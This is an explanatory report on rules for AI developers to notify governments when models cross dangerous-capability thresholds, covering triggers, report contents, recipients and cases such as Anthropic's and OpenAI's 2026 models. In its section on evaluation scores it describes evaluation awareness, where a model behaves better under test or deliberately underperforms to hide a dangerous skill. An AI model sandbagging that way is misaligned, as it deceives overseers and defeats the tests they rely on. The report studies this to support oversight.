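# Notifying and briefing governments when AI models cross capability thresholds

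## What it means to notify a government about an AI capability

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each new model for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for some action. A threshold notification is a notice to a government that a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold. The notice can be as short as an email, and the developer may follow it with a technical briefing, in which its staff explain the tests and safeguards to officials.

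Officials depend on such notices because only the developer, and anyone the developer lets in, can examine a model before it goes on sale. The period before sale may last weeks or months.

### Why the developer knows first

Training can produce abilities that a developer did not choose. According to the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at finding software flaws through general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, without being trained on security tasks. In about a month of tests in 2026, it found what Anthropic counted as "thousands" of high-severity flaws in popular operating systems, web browsers and other code.

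The people who run such tests learn the results before anyone else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design study for a hypothetical government-run AI project, starts from the premise that technical teams know of a new risk before their leadership does, so the project needs rules for reporting it to leadership. A government is one step further removed from the tests than the company's management is.

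The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model, often before or without a public release. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Its public account of the model, the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), is dated 7 April, six weeks later. The system card reports that staff had by then come to use the model "quite broadly", and that they often gave it more permissions and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the model had made its staff four times as productive on average. Gains like that give a company good commercial reasons to start using a model immediately and delay disclosing it.

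Some findings emerge only from this internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, had predicted that companies would tend to discover the flaws of internal systems through failures. The primer conceded that its argument was speculative, because outsiders knew so little about those systems. OpenAI's account is one case that roughly fits the prediction. The case also means that there may be no single day on which a developer "knows" what its model can do.

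Officials see almost nothing of the models that companies use only internally. They can learn about a released model from user complaints, researchers' analyses and press coverage, but they depend on the company to tell them about an internal one. The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one later released, because developers often run "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. They describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal models but can't compel companies to provide it without oversight already in place. A duty to notify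 is one way to start getting regulators that information.

### Four kinds of notice

Four different events can send a developer to a government, and the notices that result carry different information.

Notice of a large training run comes earliest. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to declare any run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations planned for the next six months. Officials would have learnt who was planning such runs but not what the resulting models could do, because the relation between computing power and performance is, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, poorly understood.

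A capability notice has to wait until somebody has tested the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This was a public post, but a confidential notice to a government would have the same core elements: a named model, a named threshold, and evidence that is not yet conclusive.

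An incident report concerns something harmful or unauthorized that has already happened. According to Kwon and Casper, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to file one. A developer whose model could help make a pathogen has no incident to report if nobody has misused the model yet.

Notice of a planned release depends on a release date. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the federal government 30 days of access before public release, and prohibits any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A model that the developer keeps to itself has no release date, so the 30 days never begin.

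These distinctions matter because the four notices are easy to confuse. A government can require developers to report training runs and incidents without requiring them to report that a newly finished model can break into a bank's computer systems.

### The case for telling officials

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, made an early, general argument for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). They expect reporting to make officials and companies more aware of new risks, and to push less careful developers towards the practices of more careful ones. Their argument most relevant to thresholds is that officials cannot set sensible aims for regulation without seeing the technology, and that governments are better placed than companies to deal with some risks.

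The clearest benefit of notifying a government is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview so that organisations could find and repair flaws in their own code before the model, or another like it, became widely available. When Anthropic announced the model, 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, though the company had not yet reported how many had been validated. Repairs take weeks at best, and each week of warning before a capability spreads gives organisations more time to make them. A government can pass the warning to hospitals, banks and power companies that are not customers of any AI developer.

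Notice also lets officials take part in the release decision before it is made. Kolt and colleagues suggest that national security experts who receive a report of new cyber or biological capabilities could propose further tests or other measures. Such proposals are much less useful after release, especially if the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then copy and use to run the model.

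Governments want to avoid being surprised by AI developments. Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models at all, though these general-purpose systems soon dominated the field. The Commerce Department gave more military reasons in its 2024 proposal. It wanted to know whether military suppliers could rely on the new models and whether the models were secure against attack. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use them to develop weapons, so it asked about any dangerous capabilities developers had identified.

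Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepted only part of this. In TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, he agreed that the government needed to understand the country's AI industry but found the point about adversaries weaker. Hostile actors can use models from any country, he said, so officials would do better to assess what access those actors have to all models and which countermeasures would work. He seems right that notices from American developers would not cover every model hostile actors can use. But his criticism weakens the case for notice less where American developers are ahead, because their unreleased models give the best available preview of what others will have later.

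Disclosure also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, and that news of one company's progress could provoke others to speed up. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. The government must then keep that detail secure. The Commerce Department called the information it hoped to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

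The argument becomes more urgent for people who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years and plan on having perhaps a few months to prepare. *What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asks what a laboratory should do if it believes it will build human-level AI by 2027 and will accept a delay of no more than three months. The author's median forecast is that an AI will be able to replace a top researcher in 2027 and that companies will run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. In the scenario behind the plan, companies keep their most advanced models closed to the public and use them mainly for research. Officials would then have no market signals to go on, and much less time than it takes to write a regulation.

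The essay's recommendations include sharing information early. If a new training method produced models whose reasoning people could no longer read, developers should share that fact as soon as possible, because it would change which research and governance strategies deserve priority. The essay asks readers only to give its forecast a probability of more than 10 percent. The forecast may well be wrong, but at that probability a reporting channel looks worth having, because it costs little compared with most other precautions.

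### US federal policy from 2023 to 2025

The first American promises date from July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "work toward" sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous or emergent capabilities. The companies would set up or join a forum, which "can" help them exchange information on advances in capability, and would engage with governments "as appropriate". The text sets no deadline, does not specify which office would receive the information, and covers only models more powerful than any then released. PBS's *White House sets AI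 safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) observed that the commitments did not settle who would hold the companies to account.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, turned part of this into a duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president demand information from industry for the sake of national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models on:

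- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack or misuse a model on purpose to find its flaws.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

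An advantage of this sort of threshold is that a company can work out in advance whether it will cross it, but the threshold doesn't measure what a model can do. The order did name four subjects for test results: biological weapons, software exploits, influence operations and self-replication. But until the government's standards agency issued guidance on testing, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had not tested for a capability had no results to report on it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never obliged companies to perform specific evaluations or to report that a particular capability had emerged.

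The Commerce Department sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a rule in the Federal Register to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would email BIS to declare any current training run or cluster above the thresholds, and any it planned within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

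This timetable is better suited to surveying an industry than to giving a warning. Suppose a company files on 15 April, answers BIS's questions by mid-May, and a week later finds that its model can write working attacks on power grids. Its next notice is due on 15 July. Even if BIS sends new questions that same day, the company has until mid-August to answer, about twelve weeks after the finding. That is nearly all of the three months that the Apollo essay plans for.

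The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, which was based on the order, was not yet final and never took effect. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

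### Trigger, report, recipient, decision

Every notification arrangement has to settle which event triggers a notice, what the report contains, which office receives it, and what an official can decide based on it. The 2023 White House commitments specified only the subject of reports and left the rest to the companies. The Commerce proposal was far more exact about the first three. A set number of computing operations would trigger a notice, and companies would answer questions about training, weights, tests and other safety matters and email their answers to BIS. The proposal was vaguer about the decision. The information would help the government determine whether it needed to invest, take countermeasures or improve safeguards against theft, but the proposal did not specify which official would determine this or by when.

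## What triggers a notification

A notification rule has to name the event that obliges a developer to tell the government. Events early in a model's development give the government more time but reveal little about what the model can do, while firm findings often come when the developer is about to release it. The six candidate events below differ in who does the measuring and when the notification period begins.

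| Trigger | Who measures what | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer counts the arithmetic operations in a training run | When the developer plans the run, or when the count passes a limit |
| Evaluation score | The developer or an outside tester scores the model on a fixed set of tasks | When the score comes in |
| Finding that a threshold is reached | The developer's experts compare all the evidence with a written description | When they agree on the finding |
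| Failure to rule a threshold out | The same experts ask whether the evidence excludes the capability | When they conclude that it does not |
| Automation of AI research | The developer or an auditor estimates how far AI speeds up or replaces the work of researchers | When the estimate passes a stated level |
| Jump larger than forecast | The developer compares a result with its own earlier prediction | When somebody makes the comparison |

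### Training compute

President Biden's executive order set its trigger at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act also uses a compute figure to decide which models companies must report. Any such figure goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

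Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. Developers could reproduce the skill with a tenth of that compute after about two years at the slow end of Barnett's range, or about seven months at the fast end. Either way, the later model would be far below the notification threshold, so its developer would not have to notify the government.

Barnett describes two more gaps. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. They may also learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, which would escape a rule that covers only large ones. A government could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but more and more harmless models would then cross it. Barnett favours compute limits for prohibiting very large training runs, but to keep governments informed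 he recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, with particular attention to the automation of AI research.

Compute works better as a cue for testing. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a report each time "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, grows by a set factor. Companies' own policies offered precedents. OpenAI's called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and two under Google DeepMind's.

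### Evaluation scores

A score trigger requires a notice when a model passes a stated score on a stated test. Anyone who sees the result can tell whether a notice is due, but choosing the score is difficult.

The Carnegie Endowment published a primer in 2024 on "if-then commitments", which are promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. The primer describes an ideal test of whether a model can advise on weapons. Testers would recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give some of them the model, and see how many in each group managed to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but volunteers can work in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Such studies are slow and expensive, so testers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

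Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that scores low on a fair test is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser. A high score leaves open whether the model could fill that role or only knows the textbook. Barnett makes a similar point about benchmarks in general, which he finds hard to translate into a level of risk.

That may be why few companies have committed to a numerical threshold. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that only xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse noted that xAI had named its benchmarks but had not decided how it would respond to particular scores.

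Scores can also be too high or too low. If a model has memorised similar problems from its training data, its score overstates what it can do. A score that is too low is more worrying for a notification rule, because no notice goes out. The Carnegie primer warns that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when somebody phrases the request differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools.

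A model may also score low because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". Such a model could behave better in tests than in real use, or deliberately do worse on tasks that would reveal a dangerous skill. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe" and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. These limitations don't establish that any model has hidden a dangerous ability. But a government should not rely on a score alone when even Anthropic, which has far better access to its models than any official, can't exclude the problem.

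### A finding or a doubt

Most policies leave people to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI set out its Critical cybersecurity threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No single test can establish how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be, so experts have to weigh the results and decide.

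A rule can start the notification period when those experts conclude that the model has reached the threshold, or that they can no longer rule this out. They usually reach the second conclusion first, because most tests are easier than the task that worries people. As models improve, the tests stop being able to rule out the danger well before anyone can demonstrate it.

In the first days of August 2026, OpenAI's evaluations of its model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it published that conclusion the next day. On 18 August, OpenAI still referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first model at the Critical level. The news agency AFP reported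 that OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September.

A rule triggered by doubt would have given officials 27 days before release, with notice sent on 7 August, while a rule triggered by the finding would have given them two days. Two days is enough for a briefing and perhaps a call to the company's chief executive. In 27 days, government testers could examine the model themselves, though they would have three days less than the access period encouraged by President Trump's order of June 2026.

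OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it, because theft or misuse can happen inside the company too. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Officials who heard only of the finding would not have known for the 25 days after the doubt arose that the company had a model it thought might be Critical.

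Astra is only one case, and the doubt proved justified there, so we can't use it to estimate how often a developer's doubts will prove unfounded. OpenAI was also free to choose the release date, so a law requiring a waiting period after the finding could have produced a longer gap. Still, a developer decides how long to deliberate before declaring that a threshold has been reached, so a trigger that depends on the declaration lets the developer control the timing of the notification.

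### Automation of AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could lead to dangerous models sooner, leaving governments less time to prepare, even if it is not dangerous itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) bases a specific recommendation on disclosure on this concern. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government, and its authors include researchers at American, Canadian and Chinese institutions.

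One recommendation is that frontier developers "rapidly disclose to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risks" that emerge or grow because of capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research. It explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. The reasons given are that governments need time to prepare before a capability spreads, and that in 2025 the American and British institutes had no way to track internal models.

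The paper defines two thresholds. AI agents reach the first when they automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. The test is whether the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. They reach the second when they can rapidly improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities. The authors spell this out:

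- the improvement happens quickly, for example within a year;
- the resulting systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people;
- the process needs less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training;
- it needs no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

By the time AI agents reach the second threshold, developers should have a practice in place for disclosing each new or growing risk. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they propose no metric for the second because predicting whether rapid improvement will continue takes evidence that is hard to specify in advance. They also don't define "rapidly" as a number of days. A legislator who wanted to turn the recommendation into a duty would have to supply both the metric and the number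 of days.

Company policies partly define the capability thresholds that could trigger a notification. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks "AI Self-improvement" because it could create new challenges for human control of AI systems. As in OpenAI's other categories, a model reaches the High level when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It reaches Critical when they carry a real risk of opening an unprecedented route to such harm.

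Anthropic defines its threshold by the speed of progress. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this ambiguous, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified in the policy's change log that it meant a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not a doubling of researchers' productivity.

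The difference between productivity and progress turned out to be large. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would be far past the threshold if it were based on productivity, at least by its staff's estimates, but its rate of progress was close enough to the threshold that reasonable people could disagree about whether it had been crossed.

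Whether a company's progress has doubled also depends on the baseline, so it could meet the threshold by one comparison and miss it by another. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's own rate before October 2025, while the policy's original wording referred to the years from 2018 to 2024. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* describes the threshold in a November stock-market filing as about twice the pace expected without a large contribution from AI.

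The events of November show how hard it is to tell when such a threshold has been crossed. Early that month, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, stated that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. A day later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

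Zinner points out that the system card and the prospectus can both be right, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. This difference complicates a notification rule, though. A rule based on individual models would not have triggered a notice on 9 November, while one based on the company's research would have required a notice the next day. If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, the notice would have been due almost four months earlier. Eleven weeks is also a long time to measure something that may be speeding up, so this kind of audit is better suited to confirming an earlier warning than to providing the first one.

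A research trigger has one clear advantage over notice of a planned release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. During such a pause, officials learn nothing from a release rule about what the company is building, but the company must still comply with any duty to report on research automation.

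### Results that beat the forecast

A developer could also have to notify the government when a model turns out much stronger than expected. The developer would record a prediction before testing and report any result that exceeds it by more than an agreed margin. Such a result is worth reporting even if the model is only modestly dangerous, because the company will have planned its safeguards for a weaker model. The August *Risk Report* gives some support for this, since it lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

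The method depends on good predictions, which developers have struggled to make. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin that would hold for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not yet make such predictions confidently. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

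Whether a result counts as a surprise also depends on whose forecast is used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about recursive self-improvement (RSI), the blogger thezvi recalled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's interval starts at 1.5, above his entire range, so the result was a clear surprise by his forecast. Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, so by the company's forecast there was little to report.

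A developer could avoid having to give notice by predicting dramatic progress every time. Even an honest developer might reach a dangerous capability just when it predicted and owe no notice. This trigger is therefore useful alongside a threshold, but it would be a poor replacement.

### Would officials drown in false alarms?

A rule that requires notice whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold will produce notices about models that turn out to be harmless, and probably more of them as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in its policy at the time, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If every new model comes with such a notice, officials may stop paying attention.

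The number of notices looks manageable for now. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its compute thresholds. If each filed four notices a year, one per model, officials would receive 60, or a little over one a week. An office with a few competent technical staff could read them all, provided each notice included the evidence and the developer followed up once any doubt was resolved.

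The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on what the notice triggers. A briefing or government tests take some staff time on both sides. An automatic ban on release could cost a company a lot of money, and its experts would be under pressure never to admit doubt. So it seems sensible to let doubt trigger a conversation but to require stronger evidence for restrictions. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for a government-run project, with a wide buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt development.

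### Thresholds that differ between companies

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for defining and assessing thresholds, but the developers choose the thresholds. A notification rule that relied on them would treat similar models differently. In METR's December 2025 survey, nine of the twelve policies examined contained capability thresholds. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not the automation of AI research. If two companies trained models equally capable of automating AI research, such a rule could require only one of them to notify the government.

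Policies also describe the same danger differently. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's corresponding threshold covered models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and it had no baseline date. The definitions also change over time. Between version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July, Anthropic made changes that affected its thresholds for both AI research and chemical and biological weapons.

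A government could write its own thresholds instead of relying on each company's, but it would risk fixing in law definitions that researchers are still working out. Barnett thinks nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system could drive catastrophically dangerous AI development by itself. As a compromise, the government could require companies to report when a model has any ability on a short common list of dangerous abilities, written in plain language. Companies would also have to report when a model reaches one of their own thresholds or when they change those thresholds. Inconsistent definitions do less harm in a notice than in a ban, because officials who receive a vague notice can ask questions. The serious gap is companies with no thresholds, which the common list would cover.

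### The incentive not to test

A developer that must report what its tests reveal has a reason not to run them. Executive Order 14110, which at first let companies choose their own tests, had this weakness. A company can also run easy tests or put little effort into getting the model to perform well, which is less conspicuous than cancelling tests.

Testing can be weak even when a company has no legal duty to report the results. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Anthropic admitted these problems frankly. If companies had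 a legal duty to report results, they would be more tempted to leave such gaps alone, and fewer might admit to them. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

Requiring notice whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability removes part of the incentive to avoid testing. A developer that hasn't tested a powerful model can't rule anything out, so it must notify the government unless it tests thoroughly and gets a reassuring result. This works only if the rule also specifies what counts as thorough. Otherwise the developer can rule out a danger with an easy test. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the rules name both the capabilities to report and the evaluations that detect them, and require reports at regular intervals and after each large increase in compute, so that staff can't put off testing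 indefinitely.

Outside testers have less reason to judge a model leniently, but they depend on access. METR investigated Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic could redact what METR published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A confidential report to a government could include such details if the law entitled officials to see them.

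Clymer and colleagues suggest that officials could interview or survey technical staff at AI companies, which would give them information that does not depend on test scores. Anthropic's employees had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. People in that position could tell an official a good deal about a model, even if their employer had never formally tested it for the ability in question.

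## What a report contains and who receives it

Reporting rules need to specify what a developer must give the government and which officials should read it, as well as what triggers a report. Two groups of researchers worked out detailed answers in the first half of 2024, when Executive Order 14110 required companies to report but no office in Washington was responsible for passing their reports to people who could act on them.

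### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a design from June 2024, is the most developed plan for where a report should go. A dual-use capability is an ability that could do serious harm but may also help defenders, such as skill at finding flaws in software. The designers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, then divided the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders.

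Finders discover the capability. Most would work for the developer, but outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers count too. The coordinator receives the finders' reports, judges how urgent each one is and passes the serious ones to defenders. Defenders are anyone who can reduce the danger, such as a government agency, the AI company itself or a firm that makes DNA to order.

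Each kind of danger would have a standing working group, so the coordinator would not have to decide each time whom to call. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead the group on biological weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration the one on nuclear weapons, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the one on cyberattacks. No existing agency is obviously responsible for models that can spread and sustain themselves without human help, so the coordinator would lead that group. Threats of hundreds of deaths or more would go up to the president and the National Security Council.

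Congress would require the developers of the most advanced models to report by a set deadline, with penalties for failing to do so. The proposal doesn't specify the deadline, but cites a 2022 law on cyber incidents that allows 72 hours. Everyone else could report voluntarily through an online form, and employees would have a protected channel for reporting directly to the government. A company could also sign an agreement with an agency, promising accurate and complete information in return for promises about how officials will store and use it.

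The designers wanted a sorting scheme similar to the one CISA already applies to software flaws, which ends in an instruction such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". They noted that the parties would first have to agree on rough orders of magnitude for the labels that feed into the scheme, because one official may take "high" impact to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

The design did not settle which agency should coordinate. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, condensed it into a memo for Congress and chose BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that already received companies' reports under Executive Order 14110. BIS also knew the hardware from its work on export controls and had contacts at the companies that rent out computing power. They acknowledged that BIS had no mandate to coordinate anyone, lacked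 the money for it, and shared little of what it received with other agencies.

Kraprayoon and colleagues also warned that the next administration might overturn the executive order, and it did seven months later. The best reason to choose BIS had been that it received reports under the order, and those reports then stopped. Among the memo's other candidates, the body now called CAISI is not a regulator, so companies might be less nervous about sharing information with it. CISA has long experience of exchanging threat information with private firms, and the Energy Department has classified laboratories in which to test models.

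### What goes in and who may read it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, focuses less on the reporting route than on who should receive which information. Only government would receive information on how a company builds and plans to use its models. Evidence of risks and descriptions of safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding.

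| Information | Coordinated Disclosure | Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, with results | The coordinator, then the working group for that danger | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Safeguards | The coordinator and the working group, with some details held back | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Computing power used in training | The coordinator and the working group | Government only |
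| Architecture, training data and training methods | Nobody | Government only |
| Incidents and near misses | A separate system | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

For cyber capabilities, a report under the second design would include evidence that a model can find flaws and turn them into working attacks, write malicious software, break encryption or copy itself. For biology, it would include evidence of how much the model adds to methods that don't involve AI. An official would learn more from that comparison than from a test score alone.

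The two designs differ on whether a report should include architecture, data and training methods. The first would leave them out because a thief could use them to build a competing model, and because officials don't need them to respond. This seems right for most decisions a warning might prompt, such as whether to alert a power company. But officials will also want to know how soon other developers will have the same ability, and that depends partly on whether it came from a secret technique or just from a bigger training run. The developer could state in the report which it believes is the cause, without describing the technique.

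Several features of the second design are meant to make companies more candid. Other developers and outside experts would get reports with the company's name removed, while officials with good security would see the name. The paper acknowledges that anonymity may fail, since the choice of tests can reveal which company ran them. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they report in good faith. If a government made the scheme compulsory, the law could make telling the whole truth the safest choice for a company by including a safe harbour, which guarantees that taking part creates no legal liability, and penalties for false or careless reports.

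### One report, from test result to patch

Suppose a developer tests a model partway through training, and the model finds 2,000 previously unknown software flaws and writes working attacks for 300 of them. The affected software runs phones, web servers, hospital record systems and the pumps in water plants. Nobody has misused the model, and the developer hasn't planned a release.

The developer reports to the coordinator. To judge the urgency, the coordinator needs to know which model is involved, what the testers did, how much help the model had from people, who can use it now and how well the developer guards the weights. It does not need the details of the 2,000 flaws, which a spy who got into its files could use. The coordinator marks the report "Act" and sends it to the cyber working group.

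CISA, which leads that group, has to find out whether the claim is true. It needs a sample of the flaws and the attacks that exploit them. Supervised use of the model would be better, because government testers could then repeat the result. In a similar scenario from Coordinated Disclosure, CISA confirms the finding and takes it to the National Security Council. Officials at that level need a page or two on what the model could break, who else may soon have one like it, and what they have to decide. Meanwhile the developer tightens its security. Other AI companies need the test method so that they can check their own models.

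The people who maintain the affected software need much more detail, but only about their own software. The maintainer of a web server needs to know which versions have the flaw, how to reproduce it, preferably how to fix it, and when it will become public. Once the maintainers have written fixes, the water plants and hospitals have to install them. A rural hospital with two IT staff needs a short list of what to install first and advice on protecting the machines it can't update yet, but it doesn't need to know that an AI model was involved.

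Since July 2026 the United States has had an official body for these last steps. The June executive order (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already running, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and that open-source software providers were taking part.

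The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought such promises were overblown, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to fix first.

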